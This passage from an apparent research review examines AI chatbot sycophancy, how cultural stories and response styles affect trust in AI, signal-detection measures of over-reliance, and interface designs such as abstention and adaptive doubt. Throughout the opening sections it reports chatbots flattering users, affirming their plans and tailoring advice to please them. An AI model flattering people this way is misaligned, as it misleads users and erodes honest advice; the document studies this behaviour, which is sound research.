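People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and also as more sycophantic, by 0.63. The transcripts support the sycophancy rating, since 87% of the chatbots affirmed what the person was planning, compared with 47% of the humans. But "sycophantic" is the researchers' label for a rating based on four statements, such as whether the advice matched the participant's first opinion. A person can agree with that statement without feeling flattered, so the ratings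 do not show that people recognized the flattery and trusted the chatbot anyway.

Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences is statistically significant. The £4.60 gap between the chatbot and no advice has a margin of error of nearly £6, so the chatbot could have reduced donations by several pounds or not at all.

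The chatbot may have adjusted its advice to flatter people before it gave any number. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly what human advisers suggested, apparently because it adjusted to the person it was talking to. Comparing the chatbot only with human advisers would not reveal that shift.

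### How much flattery people like

Making a chatbot more flattering does not always make people rate it higher. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one model by varying its instructions, and had 200 Americans each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one version. When a simulated user pressed the versions to accept a falsehood, the one told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the one without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic. But participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and they did not rate either of the deliberately flattering versions significantly above the one without special instructions.

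Opinions changed in about 37% of the discussions, whichever version people talked to. The instructions changed both how often the chatbot agreed and how it disagreed, so people may have objected more to its manner than to its accuracy.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, made finer distinctions between levels of flattery. About a thousand people read about conflicts at work or in private life, with replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became strong. The most extreme replies had an advantage only in private conflicts about relationships, where they seemed warmer than the merely strong ones.

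This need not contradict the higher trust that Cheng and colleagues found, because flattery may win trust only when it is moderate and sounds like a considered opinion. In the imagined quarrels, their flattering replies were GPT-4o's own answers, some rewritten in a warmer tone. In the real quarrels, the chatbot followed instructions to take the user's side, but it endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

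The harm also depends on the alternative.

| Study | Flattering AI compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical AI | People surer they were right and less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI | Slightly more inclined to ask the AI for advice; no surer of their views |
| Naveed and Fain | The same AI without special instructions | No detectable difference in ratings or in how often opinions changed |
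| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Choices moved away from people's first leaning |
| Maier and colleagues | A human adviser, or no advice | No detectable change in donations |

A user loses more by asking a flattering chatbot if they would otherwise have asked a blunt friend than if they would have asked nobody. The tasks also differ, so the comparison probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

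### Does goodwill make flattery look like kindness?

Stories about friendly machines could make people less likely to suspect flattery. Suppose Ana shows an assistant her plan for a café, and it calls the plan excellent. The plan may be excellent, or the assistant may praise every plan because pleased customers keep paying. If Ana grew up with stories about robots that were always on the hero's side, the second explanation may not occur to her, so she trusts the praise and doesn't show the plan to anyone else.

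Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Several users "reframed" sycophancy "as friendliness" and valued the support, particularly people who were dealing with trauma or had few friends. One compared this support to the unconditional positive regard that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended.

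Others on the same forum reacted in the opposite way. One gave up a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from a program that tends to flatter its users. The posts also cannot show whether a lonely person expects friendliness and so hears it in the agreement, or enjoys the agreement and calls it friendliness afterwards.

The donation experiment supports the same conclusion. The more an AI adviser seemed to agree and reassure, the less manipulative people thought it was, with a correlation of −0.41. The correlation was nearly the same for human advisers, at −0.40, so people evidently don't need stories about robots to think well of someone who agrees with them.

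The best evidence for the argument comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattery did more to convince people they were in the right if they had a positive attitude to AI. The effect appeared in one of their three experiments, with a coefficient of 0.30 for attitude on top of 2.07 for the flattery itself. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants reported their attitude to AI at the end, just after a chatbot had told them they were right or wrong. The flattery may therefore have improved attitudes to AI among the people it convinced.

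Flattery also had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Some participants called the flattering chatbot "fair" or "objective" although it had only taken their side. These beliefs about its integrity and judgement fit the supposedly infallible HAL better than Doraemon. If fiction makes people more susceptible to flattery, stories about impartial machines may have more influence than stories about loving ones.

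The argument also has a gap, because expecting kindness makes people more gullible only if they assume that a kind adviser is candid. Kindness can also be a reason to doubt praise. Most people, for example, discount a fond grandmother's praise of their singing. The robot in Asimov's "Liar!" flatters people to avoid hurting them, so a reader who remembers that story should be harder to flatter.

### Feeling understood

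The rival explanation is that flattery works through the conversation itself, whatever people expected beforehand. An assistant that takes people's side makes them feel understood. They like that and come back, as they would with a person.

In the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people described a problem, and those who rated support from an AI considered understanding and care much less important than did those who rated support from someone close to them. But when another 391 people talked to a chatbot, the flattering version gave them more of this kind of support than the neutral one did. In the three-week trial, participants also felt more understood from session to session, although the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations.

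That feeling statistically accounted for 59% of the flattering chatbot's advantage as a source of advice. Perceived helpfulness accounted for 48% and good mood for 34%. These shares overlap, since they total more than 100%, and the researchers did not vary any of the three factors separately, so the 59% figure needs some caution.

Other results weaken the case for expectations more directly. How far people trusted AI advice before the three-week trial did not detectably change the main effects of flattery. In one of the experiments on imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply more when told it came from a person, but the flattery swayed both groups to a similar degree. If flattery worked through beliefs about kind machines, the label should have changed its effect. A warm, casual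 tone did not strengthen the effect on people's judgements either.

The rival explanation has better support, but the evidence is not conclusive. Trusting AI advice differs from expecting a machine to care, and none of these researchers asked about that expectation before the conversation. Differences between groups of users are also much harder to detect than overall effects. The overall effects in the three-week trial were only about 0.2 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a 50% larger effect of flattery on trusting users.

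An experiment could separate the two explanations by combining flattery with the introductions that Pataranutaporn and colleagues used. Half the participants would be told that the chatbot cares about them and half that it has no motives. Within each group, some would get a flattering version and the rest a neutral one. Flattery should sway the first group more if expected benevolence matters, but should sway both groups about equally if being understood matters instead.

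### No comparison between countries

No published experiment appears to have given people in several countries the same flattering assistant and compared how much they went along with it. The experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim, Conlon and Naveed and their colleagues all used American participants. The closest is the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, which varied how humanlike a chatbot was, not how much it agreed with people. So nobody knows whether people in Japan are easier or harder to flatter than people in the United States, or whether their stories affect this.

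*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests that collectivist cultures may encourage flattery from AI as a sign of loyalty, while people in individualist cultures are more alert to whether praise is genuine. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation could imply the reverse, because people have more practice discounting compliments where they are routine politeness, much as Japanese readers may discount "I think". An assistant that praised everyone equally would then mislead people most where praise is rare and usually sincere.

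## How to measure trust calibration in several populations

Suppose a researcher gives the same questionnaire about AI to people in Japan and the United States, and the Americans score half a point higher on trust. The gap could be real, or it could come from how people in each country fill in questionnaires, how translators worded the questions, who took part, or how good the assistants are in each language. Researchers can check for each of these problems, but even a perfect questionnaire would measure how much people trust AI, not how much they rely on it.

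### Answering habits

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) compares how people in seven countries see language models as a source of emotional support. On five-point scales, respondents in the UK and the US gave higher average ratings than those in five mainland European countries on all three measures, including trust and perceived benefits. The British and Americans may think better of chatbots, or they may tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would also raise their averages on every measure.

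Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. According to research cited in *Clusters of cultures*, it is more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Some people also prefer the ends of a scale to its middle, and *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* identifies Americans as a group that may do this more than others.

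These habits can make a weak pattern look like a strong one. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) reanalysed a survey on experiences of love in 45 countries. The original analysis had found that love grows more intense as countries develop, up to a point where the trend may reverse. After the reanalysis allowed for differences in extreme responding, the curve was only half as strong, and the data no longer ruled out the absence of a curve.

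A simple way to check whether groups use a rating scale differently is to compare their members' average ratings and the share of ratings each person puts at either end of the scale. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) did this with 36 ratings per participant. It also repeated its analysis after converting every rating into its distance from that person's own average. This conversion can't be used to compare overall trust, because it gives everyone the same average and so removes real differences along with rating habits. It can still show whether people in one country trust an assistant more with recipes than with medicine while people in another do not.

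Questionnaire writers can limit acquiescence by reversing half of the statements, so that someone who agrees with everything gets a middling score. They can also use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people whom all respondents rate. Suppose Americans rate their own trust at 4 and Japanese respondents rate theirs at 3. If they also give 4 and 3 to the same imaginary user, who checks every second answer, the two groups probably differ in how they use the scale rather than in how much they trust AI.

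*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (Weiss and Roberts, 2018) found that the adjustment made personality scores from Rwanda and the Philippines more reliable. The method works only if people everywhere understand a vignette the same way and rate themselves by the standard they apply to the imaginary person it describes. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among older adults in eight African and Asian countries, and neither held between countries. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tried pictures instead, partly because text vignettes take respondents a long time. For trust in AI, a vignette should describe what a user does rather than what a robot is like, since readers of *Doraemon* and viewers of *The Terminator* may imagine different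 robots.

### Translation

The usual way to check a translated questionnaire is to have a second person translate it back and compare the result with the original. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, did this for a trust questionnaire given to people in China and the United States. Translating back catches a wrong word more easily than a wrong tone, so it helps to ask a few respondents in each country what they thought each question meant. Sun and colleagues also held interviews and pretests before sending out their questionnaire.

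The assistant's own words need the same care in an experiment. Cirasa and Conti describe a study in Lebanon that compared a robot speaking Standard Arabic with one speaking the local dialect. People found the Standard Arabic speaker more credible when both robots showed little knowledge, but tended to favour the dialect speaker when both showed more. A translator's choice of register could therefore raise or lower trust even if the facts stay the same, so researchers should try at least two versions in each language.

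### Measurement invariance

A well-translated question can still work differently in two countries. Statisticians describe a person's answer to one question with a simple equation:

answer = baseline + weight × trust + chance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its scores mean the same thing in different groups, and researchers test this in stages. Each question has a baseline, which is the expected answer from someone whose trust is zero on the underlying scale, and a weight, which is how much the answer rises with each extra point of trust.

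| Stage | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Only the general structure of trust |
| Metric | The weights as well | How strongly trust goes with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The baselines as well | Average trust |

In a country where people fear that the state reads their messages, they may give low answers when asked whether they could confide in an AI, even if they trust the assistant as much as people elsewhere do. The country's average trust then looks lower than it is.

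A questionnaire can pass the metric stage without fully passing the scalar one. In Sun and colleagues' Chinese and American data, for example, the weights matched across the two groups, but only some of the baselines did.

If only a few questions have baselines that differ between countries, researchers can let those baselines vary and use the remaining questions to compare averages. If many differ, they can use alignment, which estimates country averages while keeping the number of large differences between baselines as low as possible. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, applied alignment to a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions, and 62 changed rank. The typical move was three places, and the largest was 15.

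Most of this reshuffling came from dropping questions. Alignment failed for two of the four dimensions of trust in the survey, so Yang and Ma left those two out, which alone changed 62 ranks. Aligning the other two moved 36 countries, typically by one place. The overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the old and new scores. A country's exact position in a trust ranking therefore means little, but a large gap between the top and the bottom may well remain after these changes. Researchers disagree about whether a useful comparison requires strict invariance.

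A survey can pass the test even if answering habits differ between countries. If people in one country add half a point to every answer, all the baselines rise together, and the equation gives the same result as if those people had half a point more trust.

Expected benevolence is especially hard to measure with existing questionnaires. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed to cover benevolence, integrity and competence, but merged the first two because their scores had a correlation of 0.97. Sun and colleagues also use a single scale for both. But an assistant that flatters users might hide an unwelcome truth to be kind, which an honest assistant would not do. A study of friendly machines therefore needs questions that separate benevolence from integrity, such as whether an assistant would say something false to spare the user's feelings.

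### Unlike samples and unequal assistants

In the second survey by Sun and colleagues, the Chinese respondents were 32 years old on average and the Americans 42. Women made up 68% of the Chinese sample and 52% of the American one, and the respondents came from different online panels. A difference in trust between these samples could be due to age. Researchers can recruit to the same quotas for age, gender and education in each country, or weight the answers to match the population. They should be more careful about adjusting for how much people use AI, because if stories make people use AI more, the adjustment would remove part of the stories' effect on trust.

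The assistants may also perform differently across languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 language models built to choose between given options. Every model was less accurate in each of 13 other languages than in English, by an average of 1.6 percentage points in Malay and 7.8 in Tamil. The models' confidence fell only about half as much. A confidence threshold that let through 5% errors in English let through 10% in Tamil, so a warning that appears only when the model's confidence is low would protect Tamil speakers less than English speakers.

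The gap between languages can be larger for assistants that carry out tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on jobs that involved apps such as email and calendars. Their success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 points lower in ten other languages than in English. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faults in the translated tasks and the rest to faulty grading. But the gap is very small on some tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four models from 2025 answered 433 engineering questions in English and Persian. Their scores in English ranged from 0.2 points lower to 2.5 points higher than in Persian.

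So researchers have to test the assistant itself in each language, on the same questions that users will ask. People, rather than a language model, should translate those questions. In a reading test that Du and colleagues used, the models scored 98.8% in English and 94.1% on human translations, but 97.7% on a language model's translations, which would have hidden most of the gap. In an experiment, researchers can instead write the assistant's answers in advance and make the same share of them wrong in every language.

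### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to follow

With fixed answers, researchers can calculate the two follow rates for each country. But each rate depends both on how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how ready they are to follow any answer. Researchers can separate these factors with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar.

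The theory assumes that every answer strikes the user as more or less plausible. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the user follows any answer that is plausible enough to pass a personal threshold. Two formulas describe such a user:

d′ = z(follow | right) − z(follow | wrong)

c = −[z(follow | right) + z(follow | wrong)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the user follows right and wrong answers equally often, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means that the user is inclined to follow, and a positive c that the user is inclined to refuse. (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats spotting an error as the aim, which leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c.)

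Imagine two groups who answer questions with two options each, helped by an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right answers | 95% | 80% |
| Follows wrong answers | 70% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| c | −1.08 | −0.29 |
| Final answers correct | 82% | 76% |

The groups are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Group A over-relies far more than Group B, yet it gets more questions right. Out of 100 answers, Group A accepts 76 of the 80 right ones and rejects 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Each question has only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, and Group A scores 82%. Group B rejects 12 wrong answers but also 16 right ones, so it scores 76%, less than the 80% it would have scored by accepting every answer.

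### How ready should people be?

The best threshold depends on how often the assistant is wrong and what each mistake costs:

best c = ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer) / (share right × cost of rejecting a right one)] / d′

With a d′ of 1.1, and if the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is ln(0.2/0.8)/1.1, or about −1.26. Group A is close to this. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be with advice about medicines, the best c is ln(1.0/0.8)/1.1, or about +0.20, and Group B is much closer. If each rejected right answer counts as one unit and each accepted wrong answer as five, the errors per 100 answers total 74 units for Group A and 56 for Group B. The two groups would do equally well if accepting a wrong answer were twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

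The right threshold also depends on how accurate the assistant is in each language. If it were right only 70% of the time in Group A's language, the best c would be −0.77 if both kinds of error were equally bad, and Group A would be too trusting even though its behaviour had not changed. The risk formula used by Rathi and colleagues combines the user's behaviour and the model's error rate into one number, so it cannot show which of the two needs to change.

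A story about a friendly machine contains no information about which answers are wrong, so it should mainly change c. For example, when the hypothetical user from the beginning grew more trusting, the share of right answers they followed rose from 85% to 95%, and the share of wrong answers they followed rose from 60% to 80%. Their d′ stayed at about 0.8, while c moved from −0.64 to −1.24.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that didn't involve stories. In it, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined a photo with the car's specifications. Some participants could see whether the photo and the specifications agreed. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and became no better at telling the difference. Agreement didn't indicate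 better advice, because the AI was right 75% of the time with or without it.

A story could also lower d′ by making people check answers less carefully. Much of people's ability to spot errors comes from effort, such as rereading an answer or comparing it with what they know. Someone who expects goodwill may stop making that effort, and right and wrong answers would then look more alike to them.

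A lower c is not necessarily bad, and a friendly story that lowers it might help people who take too little of an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people's first judgement, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, and Berger and colleagues conclude that people generally took too little of its advice.

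These values are not comparable with those of Groups A and B, because Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person and the AI had initially disagreed. The values also depend on the questions asked. In the trivia experiment by Chen and colleagues, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.3, probably because some of the wrong answers sounded more natural. Countries are therefore comparable only if their participants judge the same answers.

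### A study that could settle the question

One study in four countries could measure which stories people know, change their expectations, and then observe how they respond to an AI assistant's errors and flattery. Japan and India would be useful to compare because *Doraemon* is popular in both, but trust in AI is much lower in Japan. The United States and Germany would add two rich countries that aren't known for friendly robots.

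A week before the experiment, participants would fill in a survey that seems unrelated to it. They would tick the robot films, series and comics they know on a list that includes a few invented titles, to catch people who tick everything. They would also say which ones they loved as children, how often they use AI, and whether they expect machines to mean well. They would then answer 20 factual questions with two options each. This records what they believed before any advice, without asking them to commit to an answer just before they see it, which could make them more careful.

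On the day, a computer would randomly assign each person to one of four groups.

| Group | What people read | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | A story about a machine that is loyal to people | Whether expected benevolence raises reliance |
| Hostile | The same plot with a machine that turns on people | Whether any clever fictional machine has the same effect |
| Mechanistic | The same plot with a machine that has no intentions | Whether a plainer picture of machines lowers reliance |
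| No story | A text of equal length about gardening | The starting point |

The machine has to be equally competent in all three stories. If the friendly machine were also the most competent, nobody could tell whether readers had responded to its friendliness or its competence. Native speakers in each country should write the stories from a shared outline, and researchers should pilot them to check that readers find them equally absorbing.

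Everyone would then see the 20 questions again with answers from the same assistant, 16 of them right and 4 wrong. The questions it gets wrong should vary from person to person. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, participants saw one of five sets of cases, and which set they saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than what the researchers had told them about the AI. Participants would choose between the two options rather than press an "accept" button, because that button could bring back the habit of agreeing.

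Flattery needs a separate task with a standard for what counts as a bad answer. Participants could write a short application letter, and judges who don't know the writer's group would grade it. The assistant would praise the letter extravagantly to half the participants and give the other half an accurate assessment. Each person would then bet part of their payment on whether their letter was graded in the top half. If friendly stories make people easier to flatter, praise should lead to more losing bets in the friendly group than in the others. The accurate assessment supplies the impartial comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels lacked.

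Half the participants would answer the questions on expected benevolence again right after the story, and the other half would do so only at the end. Asking everyone right after the story could reveal what the study is about.

### How many people?

The main comparison would be between the friendly group and the group without a story, on how often they follow wrong answers. Suppose the rate is 75% without a story and the researchers want to detect a rise to 80%. With the usual standards, an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, the number of people per group is

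n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

if each person sees one wrong answer. Four wrong answers per person give more information, but not four times as much, because someone who accepts one error is more likely to accept the next. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number becomes 1,090 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4, or about 436. A correlation of 0.4 would raise it to about 600, so a pilot should measure it.

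Four groups of 436 make 1,744 people per country and almost 7,000 in all. Many online participants fail attention checks, which should come before the story so that it cannot affect who stays in the study. Testing whether the effect differs between countries takes more people. If the story raised the rate by five percentage points in India and not at all in Japan, reliably detecting that difference would take about 870 people per group in each country.

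Even this study would miss a small effect. Detecting a rise from 75% to 77% within one country would take about 2,860 people per group, and the earlier estimates of the possible effect of stories were even smaller. If the effect is similar in all four countries, combining them would let the study detect a rise of about 2.5 percentage points.

For the full analysis, researchers need d′ and c, and four wrong answers are too few to calculate these separately for each person. Many people will accept all four, and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the standard correction, which adds half to the number of answers followed and one to the total. But someone who follows all 20 answers would then have rates of 16.5/17 and 4.5/5, and a d′ of 0.6 despite showing no discrimination whatever. It is better to estimate everyone together with one model:

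P(follow) = Φ(−c + d′ × x)

Here x is +½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one, and Φ reverses z by turning standard deviations back into a percentage. The model can include separate effects of each story, each country and each person's earlier exposure on c and d′.

Percentages alone could suggest that a story made people worse at spotting errors even when d′ had not changed. With a d′ of 1.1, a group that follows 75% of wrong answers follows about 96% of right ones. If a story lowers c by 0.17, those rates rise to 80% and 97%, so the gap narrows from about 21 points to 17 while d′ stays the same. The share of correct final answers also stays at 82%, so the story would do no harm if accepting a wrong answer were as bad as rejecting a right one. It would do harm where accepting a wrong answer is much worse.

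The researchers should publish in advance how they would interpret each result.

| Result in the friendly group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| c falls and expected benevolence rises | Friendly stories make people readier to follow any answer |
| c falls, but equally in the hostile group | Fiction makes machines seem capable, whichever side they are on |
| d′ falls | People examine the answers less closely |
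| Only the bets on praised letters change | Expected benevolence matters for flattery and not for facts |
| Nothing changes | One story has little effect on adults |

The last result would leave childhood stories as a possible cause. The survey from the week before could show whether people who loved *Doraemon* as children have a lower c than others in the same country, but people who like machines also choose stories about them. If a robot series aired on television in some regions of a country years before others, researchers might avoid this problem by comparing people who were children in the early regions at the time with people of the same age elsewhere, since neither group chose when the series arrived.

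## Design choices that could reduce over-reliance

A warning that makes people reject more answers, both right and wrong, reduces over-reliance but can still leave them worse off. The hypothetical user from the beginning followed 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the assistant was right 80 times in 100. If a warning lowers both rates by ten percentage points, the user follows two fewer wrong answers per 100 but also eight fewer right ones. This leaves the user worse off unless following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A good design should make people follow fewer wrong answers without making them follow fewer right ones, and most designs that researchers have tried do not clearly achieve this.

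### Warnings, hints and sources

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three simple designs with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw advice with a disclaimer, advice with highlighting on the words the model generated with low confidence, or guidance that left out the final answer.

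The designs reduced over-reliance, but mostly because people took less advice of any kind. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. Leaving out the answer helped people stick to their own correct judgements but made them much slower. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice.

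*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answers cited sources, or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. Sources are the more useful of the two because a developer can add them on purpose. A link to the official notice would have let Ana check her deadline in a few seconds, if she had opened it.

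### An assistant that responds to trust

A warning on every answer also reaches people who already trust the assistant too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried changing the assistant's behaviour based on each user's trust. Laypeople answered 30 science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses from lists of symptoms. For each problem, they decided alone, saw the assistant's answer and stated confidence, and decided again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The simulated assistant was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

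When participants disagreed with the assistant at first, their latest trust rating correlated strongly with how often they switched to its answer (0.80 to 0.95). Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was not. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was not.

These correlations are compatible with the figure of about 0.2 from the flood-barrier experiment because they use the average switching rate at each level of trust, which hides the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the switching rate rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, and every rating is equally common. Trust then has a correlation of 1 with the average switching rates but only about 0.25 with individual decisions. Also, participants were rating how well the assistant helped them with the task, which is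 closer to competence than to benevolence.

In the next experiments, the assistant added a short argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. A good design should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Combined, they fell by 19% to 36%, so in at least one task people must also have accepted more right answers.

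The timing of interventions mattered. Among users of the overconfident assistant, those who saw reasons for doubt on every question did worse when their trust was high than those who never saw any. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high reduced over-reliance, but a message that the AI was thinking did not help people who trusted it too little.

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulation with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each version on 30 people.

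| | Standard assistant | Assistant that adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers followed when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The first two rows cover only cases where the user and the model initially disagreed. The improvement is large, but the samples are small, and people whose trust was often very high or very low contributed more decisions than others.

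The method would also be hard to use in ordinary assistants, because users don't rate their trust after every answer and seldom learn immediately who was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from the record of each session, but none scored above 0.5 (1 would be perfect) at detecting very high or very low trust.

### Questions and confidence levels

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six kinds of support in an experiment with 108 people, 18 for each kind. Participants judged which of two meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. They chose first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one kind of support. The six kinds were a written explanation, labelled pictures, confidence levels for the AI and the user, a request to rate their own confidence and the AI's, questions from the AI about the meals, and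 a chart of past results.

Across the experiment, participants showed no ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. When the AI contradicted their first choice, they switched to its answer 46% of the time when it was wrong and 42% of the time when it was right.

The confidence levels and the AI's questions seemed to improve calibration, so that people followed more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones. The written explanations, pictures, self-ratings and charts did not significantly improve it. The result for questions is doubtful, though, because Chen, Luo and Sra write in a later passage that questions reduced calibration. Confidence levels also significantly increased the number of correct choices, but questions did not.

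Questions may help by drawing attention to what the AI has misunderstood. One participant noticed that the AI kept mentioning pizza when there was none on the plate. But with 18 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, so it doesn't show that the other kinds of support are useless. Everyone also saw the extra support on their third look at the same two meals, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the meals again.

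### An assistant that sometimes declines

An assistant can also prevent over-reliance by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In the quiz about film details, for example, people would have got more answers right if the AI had declined.

Declining to give advice may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For roughly half of them, the AI always gave advice. For the rest, it declined twice, at random, with the message "No advice available", and the instructions explained that it would advise only when this was likely to help. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

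| Participants | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The small drop among the others could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses is statistically significant. Confident participants also found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes declined to advise (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while the others reported no difference. Weighing advice on every decision seems to have tired the confident participants. When their first choice was wrong, they accepted 57% of recommendations early on and 41% later from the AI that always gave advice, but their acceptance did not fall with the AI that sometimes declined.

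Wolczynski and colleagues gave participants only sound advice, so they measured a reduction in under-reliance. The same confident people might also have accepted more bad advice if they had received any.

The AI also declined at random, whereas a useful assistant would decline mainly when it was unsure. Suppose the assistant from the opening example declines to answer 10 of the 20 questions it would get wrong and 8 of the 80 it would get right. A user whose habits stay the same then follows six wrong answers instead of twelve, and 61 right ones instead of 68. The user loses seven right answers to avoid six wrong ones, which is a much better trade than with the warning, and knows which questions still need an answer. The benefit depends on how well the assistant recognises its likely errors.

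### Correcting the story

If friendly stories have given people the wrong idea about machines, the most direct remedy is to describe machines more accurately, either in the product or at school. Ventura and colleagues tested the first option in their skin-lesion experiment. Before judging 15 of the AI's predictions, some participants saw no examples of its work, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. Another group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

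Showing people this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect on how they rated individual predictions, compared with showing them no examples. It had no effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for differences such as how readily people trust AI in general. The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added only about 3%. Their ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because nobody told them which predictions were right. The experiment measured ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would have acted on a wrong prediction.

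A text about AI's limits did no better. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that share. Puppart and Aru found that it made students reject more of the right ones.

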